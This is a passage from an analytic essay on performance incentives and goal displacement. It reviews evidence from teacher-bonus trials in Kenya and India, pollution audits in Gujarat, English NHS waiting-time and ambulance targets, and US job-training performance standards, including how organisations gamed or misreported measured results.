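F = p × T + (1 − p) × 90/7

The last term contains the average mark for an absent pupil, 90/7 or about 13. A small change in F is then:

change in F = (T − 90/7) × change in p + p × change in T

In the second year T was about 38 and p was 0.59. The prizes raised the share sitting the exam by 0.07 and the average mark by 1.66. The extra pupils added (38 − 12.9) × 0.07 = 1.8 marks, and the better scores added 0.59 × 1.66 = 1.0. About two-thirds of the gain came from getting more pupils to sit an exam that cost about $2 to enter. The charity had designed the penalty for absence to keep pupils in school, but the dropout rate did not change. The penalty mainly got pupils who were already enrolled to sit the exam.

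The pupils also took a separate exam that had no bearing on the prizes. In the second year, the prize schools did about 0.14 standard deviations better on the district exam and no better on the separate one. Nearly all the district papers were multiple choice, while the separate exam mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. Pupils from the prize schools did relatively better on the harder multiple-choice questions in the separate exam's English paper, probably because their teachers had told them never to leave an answer blank. Headmasters in the prize schools reported more exam-preparation sessions, but observers found no improvement in teachers' attendance or methods. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils' reports did not support this.

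The year after the scheme ended, exam entry in the former prize schools returned to the level of the comparison schools. That fits the economic account, in which people respond to a reward while it lasts, better than it fits colonisation, though two years of prizes such as tea sets may have been too little to cause colonisation. Whether the learning gains lasted is less clear. In an earlier version, *Teacher incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2003) wrote that pupils did not keep their gains. The 2010 article makes a weaker claim, because the later scores are compatible with pupils having kept all of their gains or none.

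By the working test set out earlier, the prizes moved effort towards the measure but did not displace the schools' goal. Scores on the separate exam, the dropout rate and teachers' attendance were no worse than in the comparison schools. Teachers in the comparison schools were absent about a fifth of the time, so the prize schools had not been devoting every hour to learning before the prizes began.

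### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

A larger trial in southern India produced broader gains. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied a representative sample of 300 rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools each teacher could earn a bonus for her own pupils' progress, in another 100 the teachers shared the same bonus for the whole school's progress, and the remaining 100 had no bonus. In the first year, the scheme paid 500 rupees for each percentage point gained in average maths and language scores, after the first five. A gain of 11 points would earn 3,000 rupees, a little over a third of a typical month's salary.

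The researchers took several steps to prevent gaming. Every point above the minimum earned the same amount, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on pupils close to a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress. Outside teams ran the tests, checked each child's identity and marked the papers centrally on the same day. About 30 per cent of the questions tested familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar form, to detect schools that had taught by rote.

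After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. Muralidharan and Sundararaman report that these pupils did better on both the routine and the unfamiliar questions, and also in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonuses. In a later study of pupils who had spent five years under the individual bonuses, Muralidharan found gains of 0.52 standard deviations in science and 0.3 in social studies. The shared bonuses had smaller effects.

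This trial also roughly compared conditional and unconditional funding of similar size. Another 200 schools unconditionally received either an extra teacher or a grant for materials. After two years their pupils had gained less than half as much as pupils in the bonus schools, although the bonuses had cost about a quarter less.

### Why the two trials differ

| | Western Kenya | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
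| Who earned the reward | All upper-grade teachers in a winning school | Each teacher, or all teachers in a school |
| Size of the reward | 21 to 43% of a month's salary, for winners only | About 3% of a year's salary on average |
| Rewarded tests after two years | Up 0.14 SD | Up 0.27 SD in maths, 0.17 in language |
| Unrewarded tests after two years | No detectable change | Up in science and social studies |
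| Teachers' attendance | No detectable change | No improvement |

SD = standard deviations.

Chance could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. The Kenyan estimates are imprecise, and the gap between the results on the two exams is not statistically significant. However, judging by its standard error, the more precise estimate for the separate exam is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of 0.11. Even the top of that range is only half the average gain in Andhra Pradesh.

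Differences in slack or in the size of the reward don't explain much either. Indian teachers were absent about as often as Kenyan ones, and the reward improved attendance in neither country. The average Indian bonus was about 36 per cent of a month's salary, within the range of the Kenyan prizes, although only 24 of the 50 Kenyan schools received a prize.

Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a small reward for a whole school leads teachers to look for easy ways to raise the score, while a strong individual reward may lead them to teach better. The Indian results give this some support. After two years, the individual bonuses had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and the shared bonuses by 0.15, about as much as the Kenyan prizes raised scores on the exam used to award them.

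The tests probably mattered at least as much. A Kenyan teacher could raise her school's score by coaching pupils in multiple-choice technique or by getting more of them to sit the exam, since an average pupil counted for 25 marks more than an absent one. In Andhra Pradesh, most questions were not multiple choice, and in the first year a pupil who attended but had learned nothing added no more to the average than one who stayed away. The same teacher also usually taught a class every subject, so children she had taught to read better could use that skill in science. Muralidharan and Sundararaman had argued from multitask theory that a bonus does least harm where preparing pupils for the exam is close to good teaching.

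The Indian gains may reflect exam technique rather than learning. Some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice, and Glewwe and colleagues point out that technique may have carried over to them and to other subjects. Half a standard deviation in science after five years is a lot to attribute to technique. But the two trials differ in so many ways that no one can say which difference mattered most. Results from elsewhere don't settle the question. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite experiments in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay had no effect on what pupils learned.

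### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Paying for results depends on someone reporting them honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private audit firm every year. The firm visits three times, samples the waste water and boiler fumes, and sends its readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The state's High Court introduced this system in 1996 because the board's own inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, but the rules were otherwise strict on paper. Each audit team needed four qualified members and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports.

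Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different auditing arrangement. Before they began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told them that the existing audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples.

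The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an audit firm to each plant at random.
- A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the firm a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
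- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely a firm's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the firms earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

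Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for soot and dust from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the limit, with 73 per cent in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard.

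The backcheck readings did not cluster just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants were saving money by cleaning their emissions just enough to pass, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Neither of these innocent explanations therefore accounts for the auditors' readings. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently wrote down a figure slightly under the limit even for some clean plants, because measuring and documenting a very low reading would have cost more. The audits were therefore uninformative even about clean plants.

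The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but some remained. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of soot and dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better recruitment doesn't explain the improvement.

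About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured emissions at the plants, including those that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points, because the reductions came from the plants that had been furthest over it. Those plants may have cut pollution because they were the most likely to be punished. The board seldom threatened closure or cut off the power when a plant was slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70 per cent of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit.

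The average reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because these plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect is still much less certain than its direction.

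The experiment alone can't establish that honest reporting depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. No group, for example, had auditors chosen by the plants but paid from a central pool. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to be useless alone. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep attracting clients despite the backchecks. Randomly assigned auditors paid the old price would not have had enough money to do the work.

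There is weaker evidence on the separate parts. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with those under the old. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a parallel trial in which government teams inspected plants about four times a year instead of two. The board cited these plants for more violations, but the estimated fall in their pollution, about 0.1 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it gives little support to the idea that a regulator can fix the problem merely by checking more often.

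The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that a regulator can repair corrupted audits, but it offers little evidence of goal displacement in the plants. Like Volkswagen, the plants undermined the regulator's goal rather than their own, and nothing in the study suggests that they had ever cared about clean rivers. The case for displacement is stronger for the audit firms, because their stated job was to measure pollution but their income depended on clients who preferred that they not do so. However, the experiment began thirteen years after the court created the system, and the researchers had no record of the firms ever measuring honestly.

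In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The same conflict of interest arises in audits of suppliers and in paid evaluations of AI models. The researchers warn that results may differ in other industries, and that over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### The limits of a short trial

A random draw decided which schools and plants in these trials faced the new terms, so they can be compared with similar schools and plants under different terms. The trials can therefore show whether an incentive caused a change and whether unrewarded results got better or worse. Kerr's case of the Florida psychiatrists lacked such a comparison.

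These experiments are less suited to studying an organisation's purpose. The researchers chose which unrewarded results to measure, and a headmaster or factory owner may not have been aiming at good science scores or clean waste water. The field trials also prevented some of the changes through which a purpose might shift. In Kenya, only teachers already working in a prize school at the start could win, to stop others from moving there for the prizes. In Andhra Pradesh, the government agreed to minimise transfers into and out of the schools. These precautions were sensible, since a gain might otherwise have meant only that better teachers had moved. But colonisation would work largely through hiring and promotion over many years, and state authorities made the hiring decisions in both places, so these trials could hardly have detected it.

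## Waiting-time and ambulance targets in the English health service

In 2001 the British government began to publish annual star ratings for the trusts that run hospitals in England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). A trust could earn up to three stars. Its rating took in about 50 measures but depended above all on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control. Trusts that failed the key targets got none, and ministers and newspapers shamed them by name. Managers' jobs were also at risk, as they rarely are in field trials of incentives. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that in the first year the health secretary called the 12 hospitals without stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. The scheme added ambulance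 trusts in 2002 and ended in 2005. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production planning.

In 1999 the government in London handed responsibility for health care in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to new administrations. These kept the same kind of health service and often had waiting-time targets, but they did not rank hospitals publicly or tie managers' jobs to the results. Comparing them with England therefore tests the effect of publicity and sanctions more than the effect of having a target. When the Welsh ambulance service missed a target it shared with England, the Welsh government set easier ones. Auditors in Wales reported a common belief that the system rewarded failure.

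### Shorter waits and faster ambulances

In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in an English emergency department. By April to June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were coming. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. Very long waits for planned treatment almost disappeared. At the end of March 2003, English trusts reported virtually nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

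Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but few trusts met it until it counted towards their stars. Bevan and Hamblin's figures also cover standards that counted for less or for nothing:

| Standard | Role in the star ratings | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 | Trusts meeting it, 2003–04 |
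|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 of 32 | 22 of 31 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 of 32 | 21 of 31 |
| 95% of other calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor indicator | 13 of 32 | 11 of 31 |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

Managers evidently concentrated on the targets that carried penalties, as multitask theory predicts. But performance on the other standards fell only slightly, so the trusts probably did not achieve most of the gain by diverting ambulances from less urgent patients. The London service raised the share of category A calls it reached in time from about 40 per cent to 75.1 per cent after improving its planning and management. Essex bought new vehicles and improved its staffing. In Wales and Scotland, which had no star ratings, ambulances reached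 fewer than 60 per cent of such calls in time, and Welsh auditors found that the Welsh service cost more per head than rural English services that performed better.

For the first half of 2004–05 the government dropped the minor indicator for less urgent calls, and performance on it got worse. Like the fall in exam entry after the Kenyan prizes ended, this suggests that staff were responding to the incentive and had not adopted the measure as their own goal, though the evidence covers only six months and one minor indicator.

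Bevan and Hamblin think the ratings worked mainly by threatening reputations. They cite a controlled study of 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, led by the health researcher Judith Hibbard, in which one group had its quality scores published, a second received them privately and a third received none. The first group made significantly greater efforts to improve, although hospitals with poor scores did not lose patients. In England, the ratings brought both shame and the threat of dismissal, and Bevan and Hamblin accept that nobody has separated their effects.

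### Gaming the targets

The trusts supplied much of the data on which the government rated them, and nobody audited it systematically. Evidence of gaming therefore comes from scattered inquiries, which makes the extent of the gaming hard to estimate.

The Commission for Health Improvement, then the regulator, plotted how many ambulance responses fell at each length of time. If staff record times honestly, the numbers should decline fairly smoothly as the times get longer. The Commission found that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" times, and some of the plots had a tall spike at eight minutes. It fitted a trend to the responses that took between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. In most of the suspicious trusts, the difference between the actual and predicted numbers was unlikely to be due to chance.

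The corrections explain only part of the improvement. By the regulator's estimate, the largest had raised a trust's performance by at most 6 per cent, compared with gains of up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin were more troubled by how emergencies were defined. Each trust decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent of emergency calls to over 50 per cent. A trust could therefore improve its score by moving a late call into another category, though the regulator found hard evidence of this at only one trust. Staff also alleged that some trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls in time.

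The problem continued after it was discovered. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that six of 31 ambulance trusts had recorded their response times inaccurately. The next year, auditors reported that control-room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls. The regulator had identified that trust as one of the worst offenders up to three years before.

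Bevan and Hood describe other methods that hospitals used to meet targets. Some emergency departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which officials measured their performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours, which could delay those ambulances in reaching other patients. Others met a separate limit on time spent on trolleys by putting the trolleys in a hallway and calling them beds.

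Trusts reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients left the department within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. The survey figure had risen 8 percentage points from 69 per cent two years earlier, while the official figure had risen about 19 points over roughly the same period. On this rough comparison, somewhat less than half of the official gain appears in patients' own accounts. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but there is no obvious reason why their memories should have got worse over those two years.

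In the most serious case, a major hospital had a target for seeing new eye patients but none for follow-up appointments, so it met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Hospital incident reports showed that 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, and a parliamentary committee thought this was probably an underestimate. People with chronic eye disease may need regular checks because their sight can deteriorate without their noticing.

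### Four explanations for a target met

Bevan and Hood set out four situations that look identical to a government when a trust reports that it has met a target:

1. All is well, and performance is as the government would wish in measured and unmeasured work alike.
2. The measured work is going well, but at the expense of unacceptably poor performance in work that nobody measures.
3. The measured figures look fine, but what staff are doing is at odds with the purpose of the target.
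4. The trust has missed the target and concealed this by manipulating the data.

The eye hospital was in the second situation, and the ambulance trusts that altered their times were in the fourth. Keeping a patient in an ambulance so that the emergency department's clock doesn't start is an example of the third. Only the second and third change the care that patients get, so only they could be goal displacement. The fourth can still do harm, because a government that believes the false figures will not send help.

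Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how far gaming had offset the reported gains. Bevan had little reason to be hostile to the star ratings. He had led the regulator's contribution to developing them, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* (2014). To distinguish the first situation from the other three, researchers needed evidence on work that had no target and on what happened to patients.

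### Planned treatment in England and Scotland

In England, the longest permitted wait for planned admission fell from 18 months in March 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. Scotland had a 12-month guarantee, without strong sanctions, until 2003. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) used hospital records from 1997 to 2004 to compare the change in England with the change in Scotland. If the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the changes is the effect of the English policy.

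By this calculation the policy shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which a tenth of patients exceeded, by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. An earlier paper, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), found that the number waiting more than a year fell by about 60 per cent relative to Scotland.

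Propper and colleagues then looked for the neglect that Bevan and Hood feared. Relative to Scotland, planned admissions rose by 11 per cent. Emergency admissions did not fall, and hospitals did not send planned patients home sooner. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, and deaths after a heart attack by 2.1 points. A target for planned treatment is unlikely to have saved many heart attack patients, so these falls may have other causes. But they make it hard to argue that hospitals met the target by neglecting emergencies on a large scale.

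The researchers also compared English hospitals by the share of patients on each waiting list who would breach the limit unless treated in the next three months. For each extra percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. It also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more, so that their waiting time stopped counting. Some of the removals would have been justified, since lists contain people who have died or had treatment elsewhere. Death rates did not rise with pressure from the target. But as Propper and colleagues acknowledge, their measures of quality cover only patients who were treated. Someone wrongly taken off the list might never have had the operation, and so would not appear in these records.

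Another difficulty is that health spending rose in both countries, and some evidence suggests that it rose faster in England. The estimated fall in waiting times was slightly larger after adjusting for spending, staffing and health needs, so extra money alone doesn't seem to explain it. Even so, the targets might have achieved less, or done more harm, in a health service short of money.

### Emergency departments and deaths

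The four-hour target is harder to study because it covered every emergency department in England. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman used data from all 155 hospital trusts for 2003 to 2006. They looked for neglect of unmeasured work and for gaming that made the measured work seem better than it was. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

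Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target distorted medical decisions but also appeared to save lives. They studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, when a spike of patients still left the department just before the four-hour mark. Because they had no records from before the target and no comparison group unaffected by it, they estimated how long patients would have stayed without it by drawing a smooth curve through the shorter and longer stays, which they argued the target did not affect. The patients missing after four hours, compared with this curve, were those whom staff had hurried through.

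The target shortened affected patients' stays by 19 minutes, or 21 minutes in the version of the study that Gruber, Hoe and Stoye published in 2023. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra admissions involved very little further treatment, so they seem mostly to have been a way to meet the target. They raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Deaths within 30 days nevertheless fell by 14 per cent among the affected patients, and the reduction after a year was about 3 per cent.

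Shorter waits probably explain this fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do. The target shortened waits by different amounts depending on how ill patients were, and its effect on deaths varied in the same way. When wards were crowded, the target's effect on admissions changed, but its effects on waits and deaths hardly did.

False entries alone are unlikely to explain the spike at four hours. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target for the week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one. Nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, and they could have avoided their fines with a few more false entries if these had been easy to make. Admissions, costs and deaths also changed abruptly at four hours.

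The estimate for deaths is less secure because it depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would have stayed longer than four hours. Gruber and colleagues checked this against recorded characteristics such as age and found no difference. But a doctor can see that one patient of 70 is sicker than another even when their records look the same. If staff tended to hurry the healthier ones, the study exaggerates the number of lives saved. The method also can't measure long-term changes that came with the target, such as the computer systems that hospitals installed to track each patient's time.

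The study is hard to reconcile with Kelman and Friedman's finding of no harmful effects, since admitting patients to stop the clock is one of the effects critics predicted. The two studies cover different years, and hospitals may have learned this tactic later or turned to it once missing the target became expensive.

### Mid Staffordshire

Critics of the targets often cite Stafford Hospital, where many patients suffered severe neglect between 2005 and 2009, some going without help to eat, drink or reach a toilet. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry, chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, reported in 2013. Francis mainly blamed the trust's board, which had tolerated poor standards and not listened to patients and staff. He attributed this failure partly to the board putting three aims ahead of acceptable care: meeting national targets for access to care, balancing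 the budget and winning foundation status, which gives a trust more independence. A nurse from the emergency department told the inquiry that staff regularly falsified waiting times to avoid breaching the four-hour target.

It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the targets. The trust had also cut staff to save money, and a shortage of nurses can lead to neglect even without targets. Most other trusts facing the same limits on waiting times did not fail in this way. An outside rating had given some warning in 2004, when the trust fell from three stars to none, but its leaders attributed the fall largely to poor record-keeping. Outsiders can't have been watching the right things, though, since the trust won foundation status in 2008 while the neglect was still going on.

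### Did the targets displace care?

The English targets easily meet one condition of the three-part test for displacement, that attention moved towards the measure. Gruber and colleagues quote a medical student who described a screen on which a patient's name lit up after three hours. If the stay approached three and a half hours, managers began to appear, and the student thought they cared only about getting the patient out of the department. The researchers also quote a nurse who remembered the years before the target, when patients spent 12 hours on trolleys and some were still there when she came back the next morning.

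The health service's goal before the targets is less clear-cut. NHS policy had long been that doctors should treat patients in order of clinical need, which a time limit can override. But prompt treatment was also part of the goal, and in the 1990s the government had set a maximum wait of 18 months, without strong sanctions. Hospitals were doing poorly at this. The star ratings therefore enforced something the health service already claimed to want, much as the invented charity's fee could restore its interest in finding people jobs.

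For planned and emergency care as a whole, the evidence is against the third condition, that patients fared worse than they would have otherwise. Waits fell much further than in Scotland, and the best available figures for deaths show no harm and possibly a benefit. The clearest exception is the eye hospital, which took appointments away from patients already in its care and gave them to patients who counted towards the target. Some people lost their sight. National death rates could not reveal this harm because the patients did not die. Studies of average outcomes can therefore rule out large-scale harm, but not unrecorded harm of this kind at a number of other clinics.

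### Later revisions

Later governments kept many of the targets but changed their terms. From November 2010 hospitals had to deal with 95 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, down from 98 per cent. Scotland moved towards the English approach, and by 2014, according to LSE, it had matched England's performance by strengthening accountability for its targets. This makes it less likely that England's earlier lead had an unrelated cause.

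The ambulance target needed more revision. Moullin (2018) explains in *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* that the first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. Call handlers often sent several vehicles to the same patient to be safe, and a quarter of all vehicles sent turned back before arriving. Under the new rules, the clock runs until the right kind of vehicle arrives, and less urgent patients have targets of their own. Handlers also have longer to assess calls that are unlikely to be life-threatening. The standard for the most urgent calls is now an average of seven minutes, so a response that takes slightly too long no longer counts as a complete failure.

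Moullin also argues that ambulance crews had always cared about speed and may never have needed a target. That is hard to reconcile with the 29 English trusts that missed the eight-minute standard in 2000–01, though crews can care about speed and still have too few vehicles in the right places.

New Zealand set a six-hour limit for emergency departments, with weaker penalties than England's. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, discuss research that found gaming in at least four of its health districts, including transfers to short-stay units that existed only on paper. They describe such gaming in New Zealand and Britain as embellishing improvements that were initially genuine. It seems that publicity and informal pressure can be enough to produce both improvement and gaming.

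By June 2024, the English NHS was missing nine of the eleven waiting-time targets in the handbook to its constitution, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024). The Labour government elected the following month has promised to restore the 18-week limit between referral and planned treatment by 2029, and in September 2025 the NHS in England began publishing league tables of trusts. The Nuffield Trust recommends fewer targets, based on how much care the service can provide. It also warns that England's performance has become harder to compare with the rest of the United Kingdom's. Researchers may therefore find it harder to judge the new rankings than the old star ratings.

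## Reported results checked against independent measures in training, schools and vaccination

The patient survey cast doubt on English hospitals' four-hour figures because it measured the same waits independently. Researchers have made similar checks on job training and schools in the United States and on vaccination in poor countries, using measures that no money depended on.

A gap between a report and an independent measure may come from false entries, a careful choice of clients, or staff giving up work that served the goal better. Only diverting effort from the goal is displacement, though choosing clients can also divert effort, as it did in the invented charity. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) make a related distinction between responses that only alter the accounts and those that also waste staff time or money. A funder that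 knows how much its grantees inflate their figures can correct for it without loss, but it can't recover the wasted time.

### Job training and the exit date

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) funded more than 620 local centres to help poor people, and others "facing serious barriers to employment", gain skills, earn more and depend less on welfare. Each centre had wide discretion over whom to admit and how to train them. Congress wanted the Department of Labor to judge the centres by how much their training added to people's earnings. That requires knowing what trainees would have earned without the training, and an experiment to measure this at 16 centres took seven years and cost, by one estimate, over $21 million. The department instead relied mainly on a figure it could get quickly, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre officially closed their case.

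The rewards were modest for most centres. Courty and Marschke (2011) report in *The JTPA Incentive System* that the average award in 1987 was 7 per cent of a centre's budget, though the largest was nearly 60 per cent. Managers could spend up to 30 per cent of an award on pay, but there is little evidence that they paid large bonuses. They may have cared more about a bigger training budget and a reputation for success.

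The department adjusted each centre's target to its circumstances. The 1987 employment target started at 62.4 per cent, which about three-quarters of centres would ordinarily beat. It fell by 0.28 points for each percentage point by which a centre's share of welfare recipients exceeded the national average, and by 0.62 points for each extra point of local unemployment. These and other adjustments lowered the target to 56.6 per cent for the centre in Courty and Marschke's worked example. A centre could therefore take on more welfare recipients without losing its award, provided they did no worse than welfare recipients elsewhere.

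Centres had more discretion over the exit date. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that under an earlier programme some centres had kept trainees on their books for two or three years after last having contact with them. JTPA's rules ended this by requiring centres to close a case after 90 days without training. Centres usually closed a trainee's case at once if she had a job on her last day of training; otherwise, they waited until she found work or the 90 days ran out. Their employment rate would have been about 20 per cent lower if they had recorded everyone's employment status on the last day of training.

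This left centres with some unemployed trainees whose cases were still open when the financial year ended in June. Suppose a centre with a target of 64 per cent has closed 200 cases, 130 of them people in work, for a rate of 65 per cent. Closing the cases of ten more people without jobs would bring the rate down to 62 per cent and lose the award, so the centre does better to keep those cases open until July. A centre far above its target, or too far below to reach it, can close them in June without affecting its award, and they won't count against it in the new year. Courty and Marschke found that centres did behave like this, and it is hard to think of a training-related reason why the date of someone's exit should depend on her centre's score.

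Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, also found that the centres that timed case closures most had the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. They concluded that the practice harmed the programme's true goal, though every entry might still have been true. They think this is because watching the caseload for the best moment to close each case took resources away from training. That may be right, but the comparison between centres leaves open the possibility that badly run centres both train people poorly and have more need to manipulate dates to reach their targets.

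### Short-run employment and long-run earnings

The experiment measured what the training had achieved by randomly assigning accepted applicants at the 16 centres to be either allowed into the programme or kept out for 18 months. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as schooling, age, welfare receipt and training centre. For each group they estimated how much the programme had raised earnings and compared this gain with the group's score on the department's measures. If the measures were good guides, the groups that scored best would have gained most.

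The table gives the share of the variation in gains that each measure could account for. A minus sign means groups with higher scores gained less.

| Official measure | Women, gain over 18 months | Women, over 30 months | Men, over 18 months | Men, over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit | 8.1% (−) | 4.3% (−) | 3.3% | 1.7% (−) |
| In work at exit | 0.0% (−) | 0.7% (−) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
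| In work 13 weeks later | 2.5% | 0.2% (−) | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later | 0.4% (−) | 0.3% (−) | 2.0% | 1.0% (−) |

In nine of the sixteen comparisons, groups that scored better on the measure tended to gain less from the programme. Only three comparisons were statistically significant even at the 10 per cent level, and one or two would be expected by chance. The relationship is weak partly because each group's gain was estimated imprecisely. Only 1,147 women, for example, had usable earnings records for 30 months. But a good measure should still have tracked the gains more closely. False job entries can't explain the results, because Heckman and colleagues rebuilt the measures from the trainees' own accounts of their jobs, though they took the exit dates from the programme's records.

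A likelier explanation is that the department measured people's outcomes after training rather than how much the training had improved them. Someone who finds a job immediately after training might have found one without it. Learning a new skill may mean taking longer to find work but earning more for years afterwards.

Heckman and colleagues list six other studies of this kind, of which four reached much the same conclusion and two had mixed results. One of the four, on a federal training programme for young people called the Job Corps, compared centres that had ranked in the top third for three years running with those that had ranked in the bottom third. The experimental estimates showed no systematic difference in how much the two groups of centres helped their trainees. The most favourable study covered a scheme in seven states that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. The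 trainees were alike and all received the same training, and those who did better on the short-run measures tended to be those whose earnings rose most. This is consistent with multitask theory, which implies that strong rewards should be reserved for narrow, uniform work.

### Selection of easy clients

Critics of JTPA mostly worried about cream skimming, the practice of admitting applicants who would do well anyway. There is fairly good evidence that this happened. *The Performance of Performance Standards* reports that cream skimming was an important feature of the programme, but that eligibility rules, people's own decisions and whether they had heard of the programme also affected who took part. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded that the need to meet targets might be the "driving factor" in deciding who got help under JTPA's successor.

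Favouring more employable people seems to have had little effect on the programme's total gains. Among women, training added roughly $800 to earnings over 18 months at almost every earnings level. The exception was the bottom fifth, who earned nothing over that period with or without it. A centre that favoured the more employable women in the other four-fifths therefore lost almost nothing in total gains, and one that avoided the bottom fifth may have raised them slightly. This calculation assumes that training didn't change how people ranked by earnings, which nobody can check. Heckman and colleagues got a similar answer from the comparison between groups, though with considerable uncertainty.

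If JTPA's goal was only to raise earnings as much as possible, selection was therefore not a great problem. But the act also aimed to help people with serious barriers to employment, and total earnings gains can stay the same even if programmes serve these people last. Selection seems to have displaced that part of the goal, though the size of the loss is unknown.

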